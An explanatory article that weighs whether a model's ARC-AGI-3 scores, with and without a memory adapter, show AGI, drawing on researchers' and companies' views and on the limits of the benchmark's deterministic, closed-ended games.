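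ARC Prize designs its tests to look for a "residual gap", something that ordinary people can learn to do and AI can't. If there is such a gap, the AI lacks at least one human ability. If the AI later passes the test, that gap has closed, but there may be others. A low score is therefore better evidence against AGI than a high score is for it.

If every AGI could solve the games in the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% there would show that it isn't one. This argument against Brockman seems stronger than ARC Prize's own, but it depends on the claim that a general intelligence should manage without its earlier thoughts, which people don't have to do.

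Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, had other reasons for doubt. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and welcomes ARC Prize's finding that it builds symbolic models of the games, an approach he has promoted for years. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects Astra to perform best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also objects that OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works, and calls his assessment very tentative.

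The adapter runs partly resolve Marcus's question about robustness. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% on 55 withheld games at every effort setting, so the high score doesn't depend on a few lucky games or one favourable setting. The runs can't resolve his doubt about open-ended work, because ARC-AGI-3 shows the player when a level is complete. ARC Prize similarly wrote in its April paper that reasoning models do best where they know a subject well and can get exact feedback on their answers.

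Two Australian researchers objected to inferring AGI from the score. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He doubts that any single test could measure all of it. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argues that a high score establishes strong performance on the benchmark but not a new category of intelligence. She also asks what tools, memory and other support a system may use when we call it smarter than humans. The answer matters for Astra because the software around it raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

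### Definitions and goalposts

Under OpenAI's charter, AI counts as AGI if it can act with a high degree of autonomy and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. ARC-AGI-3 includes no such work, so neither score shows whether Astra meets this definition. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, which would have been more relevant.

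The scores are more relevant to ARC Prize's definition, which requires a system to learn as efficiently as people and to be able to learn any skill they can. With the adapter, Astra learned the games at least as efficiently as people, as measured by actions. But 55 puzzle games can't establish that it can learn *any* skill a human can.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, compares Huang's statement to marketing, but also accuses Marcus of raising his standard for AGI. Marcus had helped develop a definition of AGI, then pointed to ten tasks from a bet, some of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence.

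The same charge is weak against ARC Prize, which said before Astra existed that a saturated score would not be proof. ARC Prize does keep making harder tests, and in its paper it calls the gap between AI and AGI a moving target.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says the games have a tightly bounded format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. *Deterministic* means that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player who opens a door by clicking a square can rely on that click to work again in the same situation. A doctor testing a treatment or a company changing its prices learns less from one attempt, because the same action may turn out differently next time.

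The goals are closed-ended because each level has a fixed winning condition. The player has to discover it, but doesn't have to decide what is worth achieving or persuade anyone else to agree. There are at most seven actions to choose from besides a reset, and the game waits while the player thinks. If an attempt fails, the player can restart the level. Someone running a laboratory or negotiating a contract has few of these advantages.

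Even within this format, the 99.9% covers only the 55 Semi-Private games, because ARC Prize doesn't send the 55 competition games to companies' servers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says a system beats the benchmark when it matches human efficiency on average across all the private games, including the competition ones. Astra would probably do well on those too, but its result is incomplete by that standard.

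ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better ones. Such tasks could last for weeks and produce far more material than fits in a context window. The choice of memory system could then affect the results even more than it did in ARC-AGI-3.
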